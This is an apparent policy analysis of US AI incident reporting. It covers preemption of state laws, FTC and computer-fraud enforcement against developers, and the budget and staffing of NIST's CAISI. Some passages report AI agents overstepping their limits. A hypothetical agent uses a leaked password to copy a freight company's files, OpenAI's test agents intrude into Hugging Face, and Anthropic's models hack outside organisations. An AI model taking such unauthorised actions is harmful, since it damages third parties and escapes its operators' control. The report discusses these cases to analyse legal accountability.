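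A better argument for a federal standard is that a dangerous model is a national problem, and a single federal office could compare incidents across companies and act on them. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But the federal government can collect reports without stopping states from doing so.

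Defenders of state rules say that states acted because Congress did not. Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" that can test ideas for federal lawmakers. He plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He also objected to a three-year freeze on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

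The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports and large developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. If the act preempted state laws as soon as it passed, developers could go months without an enforceable duty to report.

In November Trahan moved towards the states' position. She now favours "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and would leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules.

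A federal floor would preserve stricter state rules, but someone would have to decide which rules are stricter. For example, a state that required reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents that injured someone, would have a tighter deadline than the federal 72 hours but a narrower definition of a reportable incident. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by comparing each requirement separately, so that the state's deadline applied to injuries and the federal deadline applied to everything else.

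California's equivalence clause offers a simpler solution for incident reports. If every state with a reporting law adopted a similar clause and accepted the federal standard as equivalent, a developer could meet all the states' incident reporting requirements by following that standard. The states would keep their own laws in reserve in case a later administration weakened the federal standard or stopped enforcing it. The FRONTIER Act contains part of this arrangement, since it would let state attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the reporting rules.

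## Penalties and legal limits on enforcement

Until Congress creates a duty to report AI incidents, a developer that hides one can be penalized, if at all, only under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Suppose a developer signs the White House accord, and its staff later review old test records and find that one of its AI agents used a leaked password to enter a freight company's server and copy customer files. They fix the test environment but tell neither the freight company nor the government.

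Failing to report probably doesn't break federal law by itself, because neither the accord nor the Super Intelligence Force's October 2026 demand created a clear legal duty to report. The developer faces more legal risk from its promises to customers and from the intrusion itself.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that a practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A representation or omission is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a consumer lost money.

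The developer's exposure therefore depends on its exact words.

| What the developer told the public | The FTC's case |
|---|---|
| "Our test agents cannot reach outside systems" | Strong: the claim is specific, and staff now know it is false |
| "We promptly notify anyone our models affect" | Strong: nobody notified the freight company |
| "We follow the White House accord" | Weak, unless the company lacks the controls, auditor or board committee it promised |
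| Nothing about incidents | Weakest: the FTC must show that the omission misled customers |

The accord's language would not help the FTC much. It commits companies to "robust internal controls" (quoted in Rugaber et al.), and a company can argue that robust controls sometimes fail.

The FTC made a similar distinction in the AI policy statement it proposed in July 2026. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the commission does not regard a wrong answer from an AI system as a violation in itself, but a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. By the same logic, a company could deceive customers by giving them false assurances about agent intrusions, even though an intrusion is not itself deception.

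If the developer made no false statement, the FTC could still call its conduct unfair. It would have to prove a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by any benefit. The developer's silence would strengthen this claim, because the freight company's customers might have changed their passwords or watched their accounts if they had known about the copied files.

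The commission is already investigating two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. News of the investigation came a day after the accord, according to Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. Two weeks later, the commission sent each company a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators can use these documents to compare what a company promised with what happened. The FTC also plans to make top executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but the commission does not appear to have filed a case against either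 company.

A demand like this would put the silent developer at much greater legal risk, because hiding incident records from a federal investigation can be a crime. Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, concealed a 2016 data breach while the FTC was investigating the company's security. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. He was sentenced to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

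### What the FTC can win

The FTC's recent AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total. The commission said the firms had falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". DLA Piper (2026) reports that the proposed orders also barred misrepresentations about the firms' services, their use of voice data and whether consumers had consented to it.

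A similar order against the silent developer would forbid false statements about its agents. The FTC could also ask for more, since in data security cases it has often required companies to undergo outside assessments and report later breaches to the commission. A settlement could therefore impose an enforceable incident-reporting duty on one AI developer without the FTC writing a rule for the whole industry.

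The FTC has a harder time getting money from a first offender. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped the agency from using its main injunction power to go straight to court for refunds. The FTC can still seek money in other ways, for example when a company breaks a specific rule. Workado advertised its AI-detection software as 98 per cent accurate, but the FTC put the figure at 53 per cent. The company paid no monetary penalty, according to the law firm Benesch. Air AI, accused of misleading small businesses about earnings and refunds, agreed to an $18 million judgment, but its operators will pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest, CFO Dive reported. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities. The FTC notes that such an order has the force of law once a judge signs it.

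Breaking an FTC order is much more expensive. The maximum civil penalty was $53,088 per violation in 2025, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If the developer left a forbidden claim on its website for 100 days, the penalty could reach:

100 × $53,088 = $5,308,800

Large companies have paid far more for repeated or widespread violations. Facebook, now Meta, agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of an earlier privacy order.

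The FTC can also set aside its own final orders. It did so in December 2025 with its order against Rytr, an AI writing company, partly because it considered the order unduly burdensome, according to Skadden's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*.

### When the intruder is a model

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, so if an employee had typed in the leaked password, the developer would have little room to argue that the access was unintentional. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* similarly says that the act would probably prohibit the reported conduct in OpenAI's July attack if a person had done it, but that no individual operator directed the activity. No court had decided by August 2026 how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, an analysis from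 the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a rogue agent may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authority. A prosecutor would therefore have to find criminal intent in a human decision. For one test, OpenAI reduced its models' cybersecurity safeguards and left one link to the outside world through another company's software. The models found a flaw in that software and took about 17,000 actions in under two days.

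Cohen and colleagues think such choices could support a charge under section 1030(a)(5)(B), which applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. But the recklessness in that clause concerns only the damage, so a prosecutor must still prove that the access was intentional. A developer that tried to seal its test environment has good evidence that it wanted to prevent access.

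The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite also differ from the freight company case, in which the developer never chose the company as a target. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who designed a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. The program spread through university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a car owner could sue over a remote software update that Porsche meant to send and that caused unintended damage.

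Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risk assessment and who approved it. The records may help disprove recklessness, but they could also help prosecutors if the assessment predicted the intrusion.

Order 14409 gives priority to hacking cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access or damage a computer illegally. The Federal Register text specifically includes using AI agents to obtain data for a later crime. That wording fits a criminal who uses an agent to steal passwords better than a developer that loses control of an agent.

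According to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes require that a defendant knew the facts that made the conduct criminal. The developer's staff did not know those facts when the agent entered the server. If they had left the route open after discovering the intrusion and run the same test again, a prosecutor could much more easily argue that they intended the next intrusion.

A separate line of cases concerns agents acting at users' request. In March 2026 a federal court barred Perplexity from using its browser agent to help people shop on Amazon, according to Wu. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) describes the question on appeal as whether an AI company commits a hacking crime when a user wants an agent's help but the website objects. On August 5 an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed on its claim, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The decision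 would be of limited use to the silent developer because, unlike Amazon's customers, nobody at the freight company had asked for the agent's help.

### Victims and state attorneys general

The hacking statute also lets a victim sue for losses, but a company cannot sue over an intrusion it has not discovered. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models hacked had not detected the activity themselves, according to Cohen and colleagues. The two-year deadline for suing can start when the victim discovers the damage, so concealment does not necessarily prevent a later suit. The statute excludes claims for negligent software design, so the freight company might prefer to sue for negligence under state law. The Independent Tribune notes that as such hacks become more frequent, victims may find it easier to argue that a developer should have foreseen them.

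OpenAI is already facing several of these challenges over the Hugging Face attack:

- A civil lawsuit argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and asks a court to stop them hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.
- Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to determine whether its safety controls violated state consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
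- Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, served its own subpoena, as reported by Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.
- California sued in November. It alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

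These cases could produce the first rulings on a developer's responsibility for an agent's acts. All of them concern an incident that OpenAI made public.

### Why a court might reject a penalty for silence

If the administration learned of the intrusion and an agency fined the developer for ignoring the October demand, the developer could ask a court to set the fine aside under the Administrative Procedure Act because no statute authorised it. The developer could have violated the demand only if it created a new duty, which would have required the government to use notice and comment or show that an exemption applied.

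A company has another defence under the Paperwork Reduction Act if the demand lacks an OMB control number, and it can raise that defence at any stage of the case. An agency normally needs a control number when it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. OMB's regulations presume that a request to all or most of an industry reaches at least ten companies, so an agency could not safely assume it is exempt because there are few frontier developers.

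The defence does not cover an investigation of a particular company, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not use it to ignore the FTC's subpoenas. Courts have also refused to let people use it to escape duties that a statute itself imposes. If Congress directly required developers to report intrusions within 72 hours, a missing number on the form might not excuse them.

An agency that follows every procedure may still lose in court over the meaning of its statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide the best reading themselves, although they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

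If Commerce required incident reports under the Defense Production Act, a judge would decide independently whether an intrusion into a freight company's server had enough to do with the national defence. Commerce could still rely on the act's express grant of discretion to the president, because *Loper Bright* requires courts to respect such grants within their limits.

It is less clear how far the decision helps exporters, because the Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act's instructions to judges, and Congress exempted export controls from those provisions.

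### Can the government make a developer speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. A current test case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while the case proceeds. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but a preliminary injunction requires showing that it is likely to win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). He also faulted the company for relying on generalisations and hypotheticals, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A developer with concrete evidence of harm from disclosure might do better.

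xAI appealed, and Lawfare expects that the appeals court may address how judges should evaluate such disclosure requirements. A July brief in the case, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), urges it to treat the summaries as commercial speech and use the lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision. Under that test, the government may require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its products if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. If the summaries are not commercial speech, California would probably have to meet a much stricter standard. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

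The same court's ruling on California's climate disclosure laws suggests which reporting requirements might survive a legal challenge. In November it let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A duty to report which server an agent entered, and when, resembles the reports the court allowed. Developers would have a better chance of defeating a duty to publish an assessment of the model's catastrophic risks, which is closer to the reports it blocked.

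A requirement to report confidentially to an agency should also be easier to defend than a requirement to make a public statement. A developer could not refuse to report by claiming self-incrimination, because the Fifth Amendment's protection does not extend to companies.

### Pressure without a legal order

Officials can also influence a developer without bringing a case. They can let its contract expire, stop meeting its executives or threaten export controls. Members of Congress can apply pressure through inquiries. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI and called its leaders' decisions "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). Ignoring a senator's letter carries no penalty unless a committee follows it with a subpoena, but doing so invites more hostile attention.

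Supporters of this approach can point to its speed. The six companies in the accord agreed to its first deadlines 65 days after signing it, while CISA has spent more than four years on its cyber incident rule. Officials can also respond to a new kind of failure without first fitting it into a legal definition.

The argument against informal pressure is that it leaves courts little to review. A company can ordinarily challenge an agency only after a final decision with legal consequences. The October demand is not such a decision, so it is hard to contest or enforce.

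Courts can intervene when officials use threats to punish speech. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Anthropic won its retaliation claim in San Francisco partly because officials had announced their actions in public posts. Threats made in a private phone call leave much less evidence, and a company that hopes to keep selling to the government may decide not to sue.

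Pressure is most useful when officials already know about a problem and need a developer to act quickly. It does little to uncover an intrusion that officials don't know about, and a developer that expects unpredictable punishment has another reason not to report one.

### Maximum sanctions compared

The amounts below are legal maximums, and most settlements have been far smaller. Prison terms apply to individuals.

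| Mechanism | Legal basis | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Industry surveys, including AI training | Defense Production Act, section 705 | $10,000 fine and one year in prison |
| Vehicle crash reports | 49 U.S.C. § 30166 | $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139,356,994 for a related series |
| Medical device reports | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 519 | Civil penalties of $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before inflation |
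| Infrastructure cyber incident reports | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Subpoena, then contempt of court, once the rule takes effect |
| October 2026 demand for AI incident reports | No statute cited | None specified |
| NIST's AI guidance | None that binds developers | None, unless a rule or contract adopts it |
| OMB's rules on high-impact AI | Memorandum M-25-21 | The agency must stop using the system |
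| Defence contractors' cybersecurity claims | Contract clause and False Claims Act | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty per claim |
| Supply-chain designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 or 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Exclusion from covered purchases |
| Pre-release testing and the White House accord | Voluntary agreements | None for leaving; FTC action over false public claims |
| Export licences | Export Control Reform Act | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison for a wilful violation; loss of export privileges |
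| Deception, first offence | FTC Act, section 5 | Order to stop, with refunds in some cases |
| Breach of an FTC order | FTC Act, section 5(l) | $53,088 per violation, counted daily if it continues |
| Unauthorised computer access | 18 U.S.C. § 1030 | For a first offence without injuries, ten years in prison for intentional damage or five for reckless damage |

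## Staff, money and the record of completed tasks

An agency can use these sanctions only if its staff can recognize a violation, and much of the government's technical work on AI models is done by one small office, CAISI, the testing center at NIST. CAISI received $10 million for the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026. Order 14409 gave agencies eight tasks with deadlines in the summer of 2026, and outsiders cannot easily tell which ones were finished.

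### Budgets and staff cuts

Congress raised NIST's budget by 60 per cent in fiscal 2026, but nearly all of the increase went to projects that members of Congress had picked, including $258 million for outside construction. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell slightly. The table's figures come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), except for the AI line, which comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

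| Millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST in total | 1,157 | 1,847 | 854 | 1,300 |
| Without projects picked by Congress | 1,157 | 1,184 | 854 | 1,025 |
| NIST laboratories | 857 | 844 | 729 | 725 |
| AI work within the laboratories | 51 | 56 | 73 | Not stated |

The House would give NIST far more overall than the president requested, but slightly less for its laboratories. The administration wants to increase funding for only one research area, AI, and CAISI would get the entire increase.

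The main account for NIST's laboratories paid for 2,675 posts in 2025 and 2,450 in 2026. AI posts rose from 81 to 93 over the same period, but NIST has had trouble using its AI funding. In fiscal 2025 it committed only $38 million of the $51 million available and employed the equivalent of 67 full-time AI staff. A government-wide hiring freeze covered most of that year, so a larger budget alone would not have filled the empty posts.

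The Commerce Department went through two rounds of staff cuts in 2025. In February, NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including staff at what is now CAISI, according to Axios. During the government shutdown in October, the department laid off about 600 people according to OMB, or 440 according to a department official. Axios reported that NIST and BIS both lost staff and that a judge temporarily blocked these layoffs. The law that ended the shutdown in November reversed layoffs made during it.

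Congress then gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million, though this has to cover every controlled export, from machine tools to chips.

CISA has shrunk the most. According to MeriTalk, it has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, a loss of almost a third, and the administration wants to cut its budget by another $707 million in fiscal 2027. OMB said the cut would return CISA to its core mission. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) describes a wider shift of money away from cybersecurity and standards. Order 14409, signed two months after the budget proposal, gave CISA additional duties.

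The 2027 figures are not final. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. Agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11, and Congress will probably pass another one lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A stopgap normally holds spending at the previous year's level, so CAISI's increase will be delayed unless Congress writes in an exception.

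### CAISI and its British counterpart

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because people count different things. House members (2026) who wrote to the appropriations committees gave $10 million for fiscal 2026, while NIST puts the center's base budget at $11 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gets $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund.

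The center is far smaller than Britain's AI Security Institute by any of these counts. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does.

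IFP estimated the cost of the tasks that the AI Action Plan gave CAISI. With $26 million a year, the center could run basic evaluations of new models but could not add AI incidents to industry's response standards. Doing all of the tasks would cost $84 million. Rep. Jay Obernolte thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

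| Budget for CAISI | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 10 |
| Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law | 20 |
| IFP's limited version | 26 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 |
| IFP's fully equipped version | 84 |
| Obernolte's own estimate | Close to 100 |

The president's request would pay for 34 new posts, only two of them for senior specialists in cyber offence. NIST budgeted salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for most of the technical jobs. IFP assumed $195,200 in its estimate, which is still well below what a frontier developer would pay. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House in July that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them temporarily.

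The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration removed the AI researcher Collin Burns four days after he started. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that many blamed the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer. Axios reported that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of NIST now runs CAISI as well.

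NIST told Congress that CAISI would publish eight evaluations of frontier models in fiscal 2027 with the extra money and four without it. By then, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House about these reports in June. In August, Khanna asked why the center no longer published information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The center has since released draft guidance on measurement, but guidance does not show the public how a particular model performed.

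In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that this could lead officials to alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would do little for public oversight if the White House kept the results private.

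### Hiring through the US Tech Force

Order 14409 directed the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to recruit more cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force. The programme began in December 2025 and places early-career technologists in agencies for two years. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reported that only ten people had started work when Trump signed the order in June.

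About 500 Tech Force engineers had started by November 17, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). There were about 60 in June, so the programme has since added nearly 90 people a month. At that pace it would reach 1,000 in spring 2027, well over a year after its launch.

Agencies were slow to get new hires started. In May the Tech Force had hired roughly 200 people, but about 10 had started work. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's security approvals for cloud services, wrote in a post that the preference for veterans in federal hiring had made recruitment difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave afterward.

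OPM has not broken down the 500 Tech Force hires by speciality, so it is unclear how many work on cybersecurity or on testing AI models. The hires do not make up for the earlier departures. CISA alone has lost nearly twice as many people as the Tech Force has placed across the whole government, and most of the new hires are early in their careers.

### What counts as a completed task

Researchers and auditors have tried several times to measure whether agencies carry out AI orders, and their results depend heavily on what they accept as proof. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University examined two orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They counted a requirement as implemented only if they could verify it from public sources, and fewer than 40 per cent met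 that test. Of the agencies they examined, 88 per cent had not published a required plan identifying their regulatory powers over AI.

An agency that did the work but published nothing would have failed this test, so the true completion rate may have been higher. But some delays were real. The 2020 act required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI within 270 days, by September 2021. OMB issued it in March 2024, two and a half years late.

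The record for Executive Order 14110 looks much better. In October 2024 the Biden White House announced that agencies had completed on time all of the more than 100 actions due in the order's first year. That count relied on the agencies' own reports. Stanford researchers had broken the order into 150 requirements and tracked them separately. Early in 2024 they found that outsiders could not check some of the actions the White House had by then listed as complete.

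GAO, Congress's auditor, examined a much smaller sample of requirements but used stronger evidence, reviewing documents and interviewing officials. In September 2024 it reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it selected on managing AI and hiring AI staff. Most were administrative steps, such as setting up a council or a hiring task force, that an agency can finish without any company's cooperation.

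A task could count as completed even if it had produced only a draft. NIST's guidance on misuse and BIS's reporting rule were both still drafts when the White House announced a perfect record of completed tasks, and neither agency has finalized its document since.

In September 2025 GAO listed 94 government-wide AI requirements from statutes, executive orders and guidance. It did not assess whether agencies complied with them. Any later audit would need such a list, because the requirements are scattered across documents that successive administrations have amended or revoked.

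### The tasks in Order 14409

The tasks, lead agencies and due dates below come from the Congressional Research Service. An agency may have met the deadline for a task marked "unconfirmed" without announcing the work, or may have recorded it in a classified document.

| Task | Lead agency | Due in 2026 | Public evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give priority to the security of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 | Unconfirmed |
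| Give priority to the security of Pentagon systems | Defense Department | July 2 | Unconfirmed |
| Issue security directives to civilian agencies; extend cyber tools to states and infrastructure | CISA | July 2 | Unconfirmed |
| Form a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats | Treasury | July 2 | Unconfirmed |
| Identify grant money for research on finding flaws with AI | OMB | July 2 | Unconfirmed |
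| Build a classified benchmark and a framework for early access | NSA | August 1 | Partial: an official called the framework final on August 3, but the text is unpublished |
| Create a framework for developers to disclose models | Treasury | August 1 | Partial: same announcement |
| Expand Tech Force hiring of cyber specialists | OPM | August 1 | Partial: new recruiting efforts, but no count of specialists |
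| Give priority to prosecuting AI-assisted cybercrime | Justice Department | None | Ongoing, with no defined end |

The evidence for the hiring entry fits the task only loosely. On June 30, the Pentagon launched a recruitment track within the Tech Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). On August 3, the first working day after the deadline, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). It also set a goal that a third of outside hires be early-career workers. OPM may have issued this guidance in response to the order, or it may have planned to issue it anyway.

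The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing appropriations rather than new money, which leaves it unclear how agencies will pay for the clearinghouse or the cyber tools for state and local authorities. The Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. CISA is supposed to supply most of the tools, and would have to do so while its budget falls.

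### Secret tests and borrowed expertise

Classification makes the order's most important task the hardest to audit. Under the Stanford researchers' test, a classified benchmark could never count as implemented, regardless of its quality. Congress's intelligence committees can ask to see it in private, but they would struggle to find experts who hold security clearances and do not work for the NSA or a developer. The NSA's staff size and budget are also secret, so the public can't tell how many people are testing models.

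The number of staff matters because the testers have little time. An earlier draft of the order asked developers for 90 days of access, according to Defense One, and the final version asks for up to 30. To run the same tests in a third of the time, the agencies would need about three times as many people working at once, or better automated tools.

Agencies also depend on developers for access to models and for much of what they know about them. IFP found that developers keep much of their knowledge about frontier models secret from competitors, and that briefings for policymakers are infrequent and "high-level and sanitized". CISA still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release in spring 2026, even though the agency is responsible for helping defend power grids and hospitals against the attacks such a model could make easier. A tester who relies on a developer's explanation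 of a model may also not think to ask about a weakness the developer has overlooked.

IFP proposes supplementing CAISI's budget through a foundation that could take money from industry and philanthropy for fellowships and joint projects. The proposed EPIC Act would create such a foundation for NIST. This could bring in skilled people quickly, but an office that judges developers' models should not depend on their donations, so Congress would need to keep such money out of evaluations.

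The Federation of American Scientists wants to use federally funded research centres as assessors, including MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres are a better source of people for classified work, and their staff could start sooner than new recruits. But without a new appropriation, the Pentagon would have to take the money, and probably some of the experts, from other defence projects.

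### Is the main obstacle capacity or legal authority?

IFP thinks the government was unprepared for the hacking abilities of the spring 2026 models mainly because it lacked a well-resourced team to track AI progress. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, similarly says in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that agencies lacked the "staff, mandate, and technical capacity" to see AI trends coming. Two cases support this view, since the agencies involved already had or claimed legal power. CISA still has not issued the cyber incident rule that Congress ordered in 2022. When the House asked Commerce about the analysis behind the department's restrictions on Anthropic, the head of BIS said such work belonged to CAISI, an office with a $10 million budget.

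One argument for seeing legal authority as the main obstacle is that more money and staff would not supply it. With $84 million, CAISI could thoroughly test every model that developers offered, but it could not demand one they withheld. The Super Intelligence Force lacks statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and more staff would not change that.

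For incident reports, the second view is more convincing. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds in 2024, and a small office could read those companies' reports if the law required them to file. For testing, the government's more immediate problem is finding enough people to examine models properly, because the leading developers have mostly agreed to share them. That would change as soon as a major developer refused.

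Neither explanation accounts for the halt to CAISI's published evaluations, because the center had the money and the legal right to publish and had been doing so. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to authorise CAISI in law to protect its mission from political turnover. Obernolte's bill, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would do that, but its $20 million a year is about a quarter of what Britain spends. Legal status would make the center harder to abolish, but Congress would also have to require publication to make the evaluations public again, except for details that would help an attacker.
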